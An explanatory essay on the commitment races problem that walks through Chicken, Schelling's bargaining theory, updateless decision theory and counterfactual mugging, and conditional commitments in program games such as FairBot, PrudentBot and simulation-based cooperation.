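# Updateless decision theory, conditional commitments and the commitment races problem

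## Commitment, the game of Chicken and the race to commit first

A commitment is a choice of future behaviour that an agent cannot later undo. In game theory, the ability to commit is a source of bargaining power, because if one side visibly cannot back down, the other must either give way or fight. When both sides can commit, each gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. The two may then lock in incompatible demands, and if both hold to them, conflict follows. Writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence call this a commitment race.

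Two often-proposed remedies for commitment races are updateless decision theory and conditional commitments. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the plan that was best from an early standpoint, before its latest observations. With a conditional commitment, an agent specifies in advance what it will do in each of several cases. Whether these help depends on what exactly goes wrong in a race, which a little game theory is enough to explain.

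### Chicken

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight at each other. Each can swerve or dare (keep going). Each wants the other to swerve, and both lose most if neither does. The table gives their payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for a driver, with Alice's first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

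The figures for winning, yielding and crashing come from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), in which the payoff for mutual swerving varies. A value of −0.5 is midway between the payoffs for winning and yielding.

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Bob swerves, Alice's best response is to dare, which gives her 0 instead of −0.5. If Bob dares, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody would gain by changing alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises: Alice dares and Bob swerves, or the reverse. Mutual swerving isn't an equilibrium, because either driver could gain half a point by daring instead.

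Nothing in the payoffs favours one of these equilibria over the other. So what should Alice do if she cannot see Bob's choice? Let q be the probability that she gives to Bob daring. Daring then earns her −10q on average, and swerving earns −q − 0.5(1 − q), which comes to −0.5 − 0.5q. Daring is better when q is below 1/19, a little over 5%. (In a third equilibrium each driver dares with exactly that probability, and they crash about once in 361 games.)

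Two drivers who are each 97% sure that the other will swerve will therefore both dare, and crash. Each choice was the best one ex ante (before the relevant facts were known) but a terrible one ex post (afterwards). Even very capable agents can end up in a conflict that they both regret, because they have to choose before they learn those facts.

### How giving up an option can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why a bargainer might want fewer options in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He considered a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little, since the seller knows it is false. But suppose the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it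 is worth to him. His claim is now true, so the seller can only accept his offer or lose the sale.

A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. The buyer gained by making himself unable to concede. In Schelling's phrase, freedom in bargaining "may be freedom to capitulate". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself.

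In Chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window is the equivalent of the bet. If Alice only announces that she will dare, Bob can doubt it, because he knows she would rather swerve than crash. Once she has thrown out the wheel, Bob can either swerve and get −1 or dare and get −10, so he swerves and Alice gets 0, the best payoff in the game.

Her commitment works only if Bob sees her throw the wheel away and responds by taking the best option left to him. Schelling stressed the first condition, because a commitment that the other side doesn't know about gives up flexibility for nothing. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. When people there bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if they bargain by letter and a vow takes effect on signing, a buyer may sign a vow to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller's vow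 to accept no less than $19,000 is already in the post. They then can't make a sale, although both would have preferred one at any price in between.

Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment crash, and with these payoffs they get −10 each. If Alice throws out her wheel without looking, she wins if Bob still has his and crashes if he doesn't. Suppose that if she kept her wheel, she would yield to a Bob who had thrown his out, and otherwise both would swerve. The earlier calculation then applies, and she does better by throwing out her wheel as long as she thinks the chance that Bob has thrown out his is below 1 in 19. Caution can prevent this, and Schelling noted that the fear of simultaneous commitment deters people from committing at all. But it no longer deters a side that becomes confident enough that the other will yield.

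### The race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, asked what this old piece of bargaining theory implies for agents that can bind themselves easily, especially future AI systems able to rewrite their own code. The argument is informal, with no model, and concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word. These agents choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, so they give no weight to history, including whether somebody created their present predicament on purpose.

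A consequentialist agent yields to a commitment that it has learned of. When Bob sees that Alice has removed her steering wheel, he may think she has behaved outrageously, but her behaviour is in the past, and swerving is better for him than crashing. The same indifference to the past makes the agent willing to exploit others by threatening anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo calls consequentialists both "bullies" and "cowards". When two of them interact, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does. Each can work this out, so each has a reason to commit early.

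Kokotajlo explains that who commits first depends on the order in which each agent, on its own timeline, learns about the others and makes its choices, rather than on clock time. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard of it, committing earlier gains her nothing, because his decision was not a response to hers. Conversely, if Bob works out on Monday that Alice will commit on Wednesday, and adapts to that, Alice has in effect moved first. Schelling had already described a version of this with his letter-writers. The party known to be out of reach of messages has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot arrive in time to deter his own.

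When learning determines the order of moves, finding out more before a big irreversible decision, which is ordinarily sensible, can put an agent at a disadvantage. The agent may learn what the other side has committed to, and a consequentialist that learns of such a commitment will give in to it. Thinking longer also gives the other side more time to commit. Kokotajlo claims that the pull towards early commitment will make agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, though not that they will ignore the value of further thought. Agents that commit early do so in ignorance, and even one much wiser than any human might bind itself before it is wise in the relevant ways.

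Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or to grab the larger share and end the game. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to grab just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents in a commitment race would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner.

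### Reputation, and how rare costly fights are

One reason people rarely throw their steering wheels out of the window to win at Chicken is reputation. A child who hands over lunch money today may face the same demand tomorrow, so even a pure consequentialist can have grounds to refuse. Kokotajlo accepts that this settles most everyday cases, where the stakes are low, but replies that in some cases the stakes will be high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, for the agent to give in anyway. His post also cites the folk theorem, a result about repeated games, to argue that repetition doesn't fully protect the agent. The theorem shows that very lopsided arrangements can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly, because players who depart from them can be punished. It doesn't show that the first to commit will get the arrangement it wants, so it supports the argument less than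 the post suggests.

A second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so they might also be rare among advanced AI systems. Kokotajlo gives several replies. A machine could edit its code to adopt a devastating commitment, such as a "grim trigger", which punishes a single offence for ever, whereas a person can hardly summon lifelong resolve at will. It could also find it easier to convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because they may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness. Brutal threats and costly fights also do occur among people, especially where there is no government, and the aim should be for AI systems to do better.

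The replies about code and credibility seem the strongest, because they fit an explanation of human peacefulness that Schelling had already offered. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. The methods they have are mostly ambiguous or uncertain, and even the house-buyer's bet can fail if the seller finds the third party and pays for a release. If fights over incompatible demands are rare partly because binding oneself is hard, we can infer little from their rarity about agents who can bind themselves easily. The replies about retaliation and reputation are more speculative, since they depend on how many powerful agents there are and how evenly matched they are.

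These arguments do not make disaster the expected result. Kokotajlo described the claims in his post as "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was a big one, though in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to think about. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) relied on the idea that an agent can resist influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped that the proposal would keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating.

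### Wanting the same outcome and wanting different ones

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that it is a mistake to treat a commitment race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. In a collective action problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma as people usually discuss it, the players agree on a Pareto-optimal outcome they want to reach, but their individual incentives keep them from it. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which Pareto-optimal outcome to aim for. Chicken is a bargaining problem because every outcome except the crash is Pareto-optimal, and Alice and Bob rank those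 three outcomes in opposite orders. Schelling made a similar distinction in 1956 between the "efficiency" side of bargaining, where the parties look for changes that benefit both, and the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other.

Agents that can make credible commitments can solve collective action problems by each committing to do its part if and only if the others do theirs. This works because the agents agree on the outcome their commitments refer to, whereas Alice and Bob have no agreed outcome. DiGiovanni adds that greater capability should help agents escape collective action problems, which are in a sense posed by nature, but that bargaining problems are posed by other agents, who may also be growing more capable.

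A commitment race is partly a collective action problem, since everyone would prefer a slower race, and partly a conflict of interest. If Alice and Bob agreed to study for a year before either made a commitment, they would be much better informed but would still disagree about who should swerve.

### Two faults in a hurried commitment

Suppose Alice has thrown out her steering wheel early and in a hurry. Her commitment to dare is unconditional, so she will dare whatever anyone else does. This commitment has two separate problems.

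An early commitment may leave out contingencies, which are circumstances that would change which action is best. For example, Alice may never have considered that a few drivers dare no matter what they see. Her commitment guarantees a crash against one of them, and if she had thought of such drivers and believed them common enough, she would have wanted to keep her wheel. Macé and colleagues stress that agents with limited powers of thought can fail to conceive of a possibility at all, which is worse than thinking it improbable. Their example from bargaining is an attitude to fairness that one's counterpart turns out to hold. The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think of such things.

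The commitment is also designed not to depend on Bob's choice. An agent's choice depends on a fact if the choice would have been different had the fact been different. If Alice would swerve on seeing Bob's wheel fly out, her choice depends on his, and he can exploit that. Alice wants Bob's choice to depend on hers without hers depending on his, and Bob wants the reverse. If both make their choices independent of the other's, each must act on a guess about the other, and they can crash. DiGiovanni describes the incentive in terms of demands. An agent that waits until it knows what the other side will demand has lost the chance to influence the bargain with its own demand.

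More thought would help Alice a lot if she had overlooked a type of driver, but it would not obviously change her wish to keep her choice independent of Bob's. Suppose she has unlimited time, has listed every kind of driver on the road and knows how common each kind is. If she concludes that the oncoming driver will very probably yield, she still does best by throwing out the wheel before she can learn what he has done. She has considered every contingency, and her remaining ignorance about Bob is deliberate.

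Both of the usual remedies address commitments that overlook some contingencies. A conditional commitment can include exceptions for unusual opponents. An updateless agent need not foresee everything, because it can work out what it should have committed to when a situation arises, although Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness, and conditional commitments generally, seem to solve the problem of overlooked contingencies. It is disputed whether they also remove each agent's incentive to make its choice depend less on the choices of others. DiGiovanni says they do not, which would mean that Alice and Bob could both adopt the remedies and still crash.

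## How updateless decision theory chooses

Throwing out the steering wheel helps Alice only if she does it in time. Updateless decision theory (UDT) offers a way to get the same effect with the wheel still in place. An updateless agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. It judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it held before those observations. Standard theories of rational choice are updateful, meaning that an agent chooses each action by the probabilities it holds after its latest observation.

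### Counterfactual mugging

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how the two kinds of agent differ. Omega, an honest predictor that never errs, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000, or $450, while a policy of refusing is worth $0. Anyone who could bind themselves at that point would do well to agree to pay. Once the coin has landed heads, an updateful agent gives tails a probability of zero. It refuses because paying would only lose it $100. An updateless agent still uses its prior, which gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so it pays.

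*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) sets the prize at $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 on average. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed. If you had known beforehand, you could have signed a contract with a third party, like Schelling's house-buyer, agreeing to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay Omega the $100. Since you had no chance to do this, you will pay only if your way of making decisions leads you to.

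Agents that follow either of the two best-known decision theories refuse to pay after heads. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about. Evidential decision theory ranks them by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken each one. Both kinds of agent would have agreed to pay, though, if someone had asked them early enough. This conflict between earlier and later choices is called dynamic inconsistency, and it also occurs when someone sets an early alarm and then keeps snoozing it. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, the deadline for agreeing depends on the theory. A causal agent must commit to paying before Omega examines it, because afterwards its choice can no longer cause a different prediction. An evidential agent would still agree after the examination, provided it had not yet seen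 the coin.

### The rule

Macé and colleagues write the updateless rule as a sum. For each policy s, the agent computes

U(s) = Σ P(s → o) × u(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o. Here u(o) measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and P(s → o) is the probability of that outcome supposing that the agent follows s. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. All the probabilities come from the prior, so nothing that the agent observes later changes the sum. What it observes only determines which part of the chosen policy it has to carry out.

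Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at various points. When the agent chooses an output for some input, it determines what its program returns wherever the world runs it on that input. It also determines what an accurate predictor concludes about it, even if the predictor made its prediction long ago.

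In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100 and the prize is $10,000. One branch of the world program runs the agent on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if it pays. The other branch runs the predictor, which computes what the agent would do on "heads" and adds the prize if it would pay. Paying leaves the agent with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities when the agent cannot compute the consequences of its own output exactly, but did not explain how the agent should estimate them.

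### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1, chose an output only for the input the agent had actually received. In 2010 Dai found a case where this goes wrong. Omega copies you and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Suppose you are copy 1 and consider your options one at a time. You might think that the other copy will choose whatever you choose, in which case you expect nothing from either option. Or you might think that the other copy will choose the opposite. Then A and B are both worth $10, and you may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

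The corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies. There are four: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B, and the reverse. The last two are each worth $10 per copy. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, and then each takes the action the policy assigns to its number. McAllister (2011) compares the two versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In UDT 1, the agent computes an expected utility for each output, given the input it has received, whereas in UDT 1.1 it computes one for each complete mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input.

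The same fault can cost an agent money even without a tie. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, a UDT 1 agent may take the $10 if, for instance, its prior makes it confident that it would have taken $10 had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.1 agent sees that the best of the four policies is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

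The correction works because the copies share a program and want the same thing. In Chicken, Alice and Bob want different things, so there is no single best policy for them both to compute.

### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues apply the rule to a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent is a predictor. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she makes her own. However, the predictor foresees her whole policy and makes the move that is best for itself given that policy. Alice can see either of two moves and respond to each in two ways, so she has four policies. The table shows the result of each, using the payoffs from the earlier game between Alice and Bob.

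| Alice's policy | Predictor's payoff if it swerves | Predictor's payoff if it dares | Predictor's move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −0.5 | 0 | Dares | −1 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | −1 | 0 | Dares | −1 |
| Copy the predictor | −0.5 | −10 | Swerves | −0.5 |
| Always dare | −1 | −10 | Swerves | 0 |

The predictor's move depends only on how Alice would reply to a dare. If she would swerve, the predictor gets 0 by daring, more than it could get by swerving. If she would dare, daring leads to a crash, so the predictor swerves. Once it has swerved, daring earns Alice half a point more than swerving. Always daring is therefore her best policy, judged by the prior.

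An updateful Alice sees the predictor's move and does the opposite, since that is her best response. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. An updateless Alice also moves second, but she has in effect moved first, and she gets 0.

Game theorists usually rule out plans like hers, often by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame-perfect: every player's plan must be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Daring in reply to a dare fails this test, but UDT drops the requirement. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of a woman who threatens to hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her. After a theft, carrying out the threat only leaves her even worse off. But if thieves mostly leave such people alone, she rarely has to carry it out, and the policy can be worth having. Alice never has to carry out her threat against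 a predictor that always responds to her policy, but she would risk a crash against one that might dare whatever her policy is.

### Learning a fact and depending on it

Updateless agents don't have to avoid information, because they can learn a fact without letting their choice depend on it. Alice need not shut her eyes in case she sees Bob's wheel fly out. She sees the predictor's move, for example, but under her best policy she does the same thing whatever it is.

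In many other cases the best policy makes full use of what the agent sees. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those remaining: 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, then 3/8 if the second was red too. An ordinary updateful agent would give the same answers. The updateless agent reaches them by using its prior to choose a policy, without revising the prior.

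Information can harm updateful agents more than updateless ones. Suppose that a screen hides the predictor's move from an updateful Alice, leaving her only two policies, always swerve and always dare. If she takes into account that the predictor foresees her choice, she dares and gets 0. Without the screen, she swerves when she sees a dare, so the predictor dares and she gets −1. She would sacrifice up to one point to keep the screen. An updateless Alice gets 0 with or without it.

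More generally, a new observation gives an updateless agent more policies to choose from and removes none, because the agent can always follow a policy that ignores the observation. The best policy available with the observation is therefore at least as good, judged by the agent's prior, as the best one available without it. The exception is when somebody penalises the agent for having learned something, regardless of what it then does.

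The agent must still use its prior to decide which facts its actions will depend on. Whether responding to a fact is worth the risk of being exploited depends on the prior, so an agent whose prior is badly wrong may commit to ignoring the facts it most needs. It can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

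In the predictor game, the best policy according to Alice's prior is to take the same action whatever the predictor does. Because she is updateless, she can follow this policy without a commitment device, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Philosophers had already distinguished several ways of dealing with a foreseeable change of mind. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and drops it later. A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards, predicting what she will do at each later point and adopting only plans she will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even if something else looks better when the time comes. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier are the best-known defenders of resolute choice. Philosophers have used the term "resolute choice" sometimes for an inner power to bind oneself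 and sometimes for a view about what an agent should take into account when it acts.

If a sophisticated chooser hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss, she foresees that she will refuse on heads, so she expects to gain nothing from the game. She is not dynamically inconsistent in the ordinary philosophical sense, because she never makes a plan she later abandons. But she would pay up to $450 for a contract that made her hand over the $100, and she would change her own way of choosing if she could. The resolute chooser has an expected gain of $450 without a contract. In the predictor version of Chicken, a sophisticated Alice does the opposite of the predictor, while a resolute Alice always dares.

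UDT resembles resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan she has adopted, but UDT doesn't require her to have adopted one. In Nesov's version of the mugging, nobody has had the chance to adopt a plan, yet an updateless agent still pays.

This also changes the reason for acting. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) examines why a resolution you made yesterday should bind you today, using the toxin puzzle, in which you win a prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you later drink it. Promising yourself to drink it doesn't seem to solve the puzzle, because the recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it, and here you are both. A defender of UDT doesn't need to appeal to a promise. On this view, you should pay Omega because paying is part of the policy that was best by the prior, even if you never resolved to do anything.

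A defender of updateful choice could reply that the refuser's only problem was that it could not commit before the toss, and that its rule is not at fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory in this way, discussing cases in which agents who cannot bind themselves make a series of choices with disastrous consequences. They held that a rule is no worse for leading to disaster if it does so only for such agents. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) shows that this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If the claim is rejected, an updateful agent's losses do count against its rule, though how heavily is a further question.

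Meacham's cohesive decision theory is similar to UDT. The agent evaluates plans using its initial probabilities and takes the action that the best plan prescribes. Unlike Dai, Meacham does not model the agent as a program. His theory has causal and evidential versions.

### The objection that paying is a known loss

The main objection to UDT is that, after heads, you know you are giving away $100 for nothing. Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again and that paying will change nothing else, so you have no reputation to protect. A critic can accept that the predictor is perfect, and even that refusing would have lost you the prize if the coin had landed tails, and still object to giving up real money for the sake of something you know didn't happen.

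The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a parallel objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT. He considers a case with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both, since you can see what is in them and will leave with $1,000 more than if you took only the second. He thinks people who take only the second box choose irrationally, even though almost all of them become millionaires and most people who take both leave with $1,000.

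One reply in the discussion under Nesov's post is that if you want to be the sort of person who pays on heads, you have to pay when heads comes up. But the critic can agree that it was good to be such a person and still deny that paying is now rational.

A symmetrical version of the mugging is harder for the critic to answer. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $1,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays finishes $900 ahead on both heads and tails. An agent that considers only what its payment will cause refuses to pay, because the prize depends on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way, and so it always gets nothing. In the original mugging, the payer could look like someone settling a lost bet, but here someone who always pays never loses money. A critic who shares Schwarz's view can still call the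 refusal rational, but must then defend a rule that does worse however the coin lands.

Critics also ask why this unrealised possibility should count and not others. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega's reward is $1,000. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $450 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing $1,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, so UDT does not always favour paying. An updateless agent weighs all such possibilities by its prior, and pays because it considers Omega much more likely than No-mega. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the choice depend heavily on the prior.

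Even an agent that agrees with the critics may not stay updateful for long if it can rewrite its own code. Before the toss, it gains $450 in expectation by turning itself into an agent that pays. If it reasons causally, it has to do this before Omega examines it, which gives it a reason to hurry.

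## How conditional commitments work

An agent can bind itself to a plan with several branches without becoming updateless, by making a conditional commitment. The commitment may depend on events, on what others do or on what others have committed to. Something outside the agent, such as a contract or a machine, makes it binding.

Alice could make her commitment depend on an event by fitting her car with a lock that holds the steering wheel straight unless the road is icy. A shop that advertises a television for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price makes its price depend on its competitors' prices. The parties to a contract make their commitments depend on each other's, because each signature binds the signer only if the other party signs too.

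A commitment that depends on ice is easy to interpret, because the ice doesn't depend on Alice. One that depends on Bob's action is just as clear if Bob acts first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice could commit to copying whatever Bob does. If Bob knew this and moved first, he would do best to cooperate. But if Bob's action also depends on Alice's, the two commitments may not determine what happens.

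### When two commitments refer to each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Conditional commitments can also leave the outcome undetermined. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

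In 1971 Nigel Howard avoided such circles by arranging commitments in levels. At the lowest level a player chooses an action, and at each higher level she chooses a rule for responding to the other player's rules one level down, so no rule refers back to itself. The model found few applications, perhaps because it is so complicated.

Kalai and colleagues solve this more simply by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment and not on the action that results from it. They use the word "device" for anything that can hold a commitment, such as an advertisement, a lawyer or a computer program. Every device must specify one action in reply to each device the other player might choose. The retailers' advertisements meet this requirement if each promises to undercut the price the other has posted. Both have posted $500, so both sell at $450.

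Another of their examples is a divorcing couple whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, so there is no circularity to resolve. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they reach a cooperative settlement, and neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive.

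### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and returns an action. If Alice submits program a and Bob submits program b, Alice's program returns the action a(b) and Bob's returns b(a), so her payoff is u(a(b), b(a)). A program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. When Alice replaces a, she may change Bob's action b(a) as well as her own, which she could not do in the ordinary game.

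Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If Alice submits it and Bob submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the program to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

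This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text. But people who write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, would find it very hard to write identical ones, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

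*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes a trade-off between robustness and avoiding circularity. A program that responds to the other program's identity avoids circularity, but it cannot cooperate with a differently written program that would have made all the same decisions. A more robust program has to respond to what the other program will do, which reintroduces the circularity. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither finishes.

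### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that search for proofs about each other instead of running each other. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs behave.

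Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot does against a copy of itself, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. The natural but wrong guess is that both programs defect because each waits for a proof about the other and finds none.

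The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if the axioms can be used to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they can also be used to prove P itself. We expect whatever has a proof to be true, but a consistent set of axioms cannot in general be used to prove this about its own proofs. For example, if we could prove "if '0 = 1' has a proof, then 0 = 1" from the axioms, then by Löb's theorem we could also prove that 0 = 1.

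Now let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate.
2. When the opponent is another FairBot, a proof of P would therefore make P true. The axioms can prove this much just from the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof of P, and both cooperate.

The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

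The original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for that case. Two FairBots still cooperate if each one's k is large enough, even if the two values differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of such bounded programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

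Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP that the same argument works for defection, because "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. Swapping them gives a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of that program defect. The proof search works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer has to choose which outcome it tries to prove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this choice is easy, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

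FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. For the extra test, PrudentBot has to assume that the axioms are consistent, since otherwise it could not rule out that FairBot finds a proof of something false.

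It is unclear how far this applies to real software, since few complex programs are easy to prove things about. Oesterheld and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents with good beliefs about each other. It is an open question whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces a way for programs to simulate each other without continuing forever. With a small probability, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's simulated move. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

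If Alice and Bob both submit this program, hers will probably simulate his, which will probably simulate hers, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance e of cooperating straight away, so the chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average number of simulations is (1 − e)/e, or nine if e is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so Alice and Bob always both cooperate.

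Could Bob do better with a different program? Suppose he submits one that cooperates with probability q when it plays Alice's. Bob's program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it cannot behave well in one and badly in the other. Alice's program therefore cooperates with probability p = e + (1 − e)q. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bob gets on average

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q²

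The slope of this expression in q is 3 − 5e − 2(1 − e)q. Its lowest value is 1 − 3e, at q = 1. If e is at most 1/3, the slope is never negative, so full cooperation is Bob's best reply and earns him 3. If e is larger, Alice's program cooperates too readily, and Bob gains by sometimes defecting. With e = 1/2, for instance, he gets 3.125 by cooperating half the time. The limit on e depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and there e can be as high as 2/3.

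The table shows what each program does against four simple opponents. The reworded copy differs from the original only in details that don't affect how it works.

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
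| Simulating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability e |

Oesterheld also proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, so two players can cooperate even if they choose quite different methods. PrudentBot can join them in cooperating if it tolerates a small chance that its opponent cooperates with a defector. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of the others.

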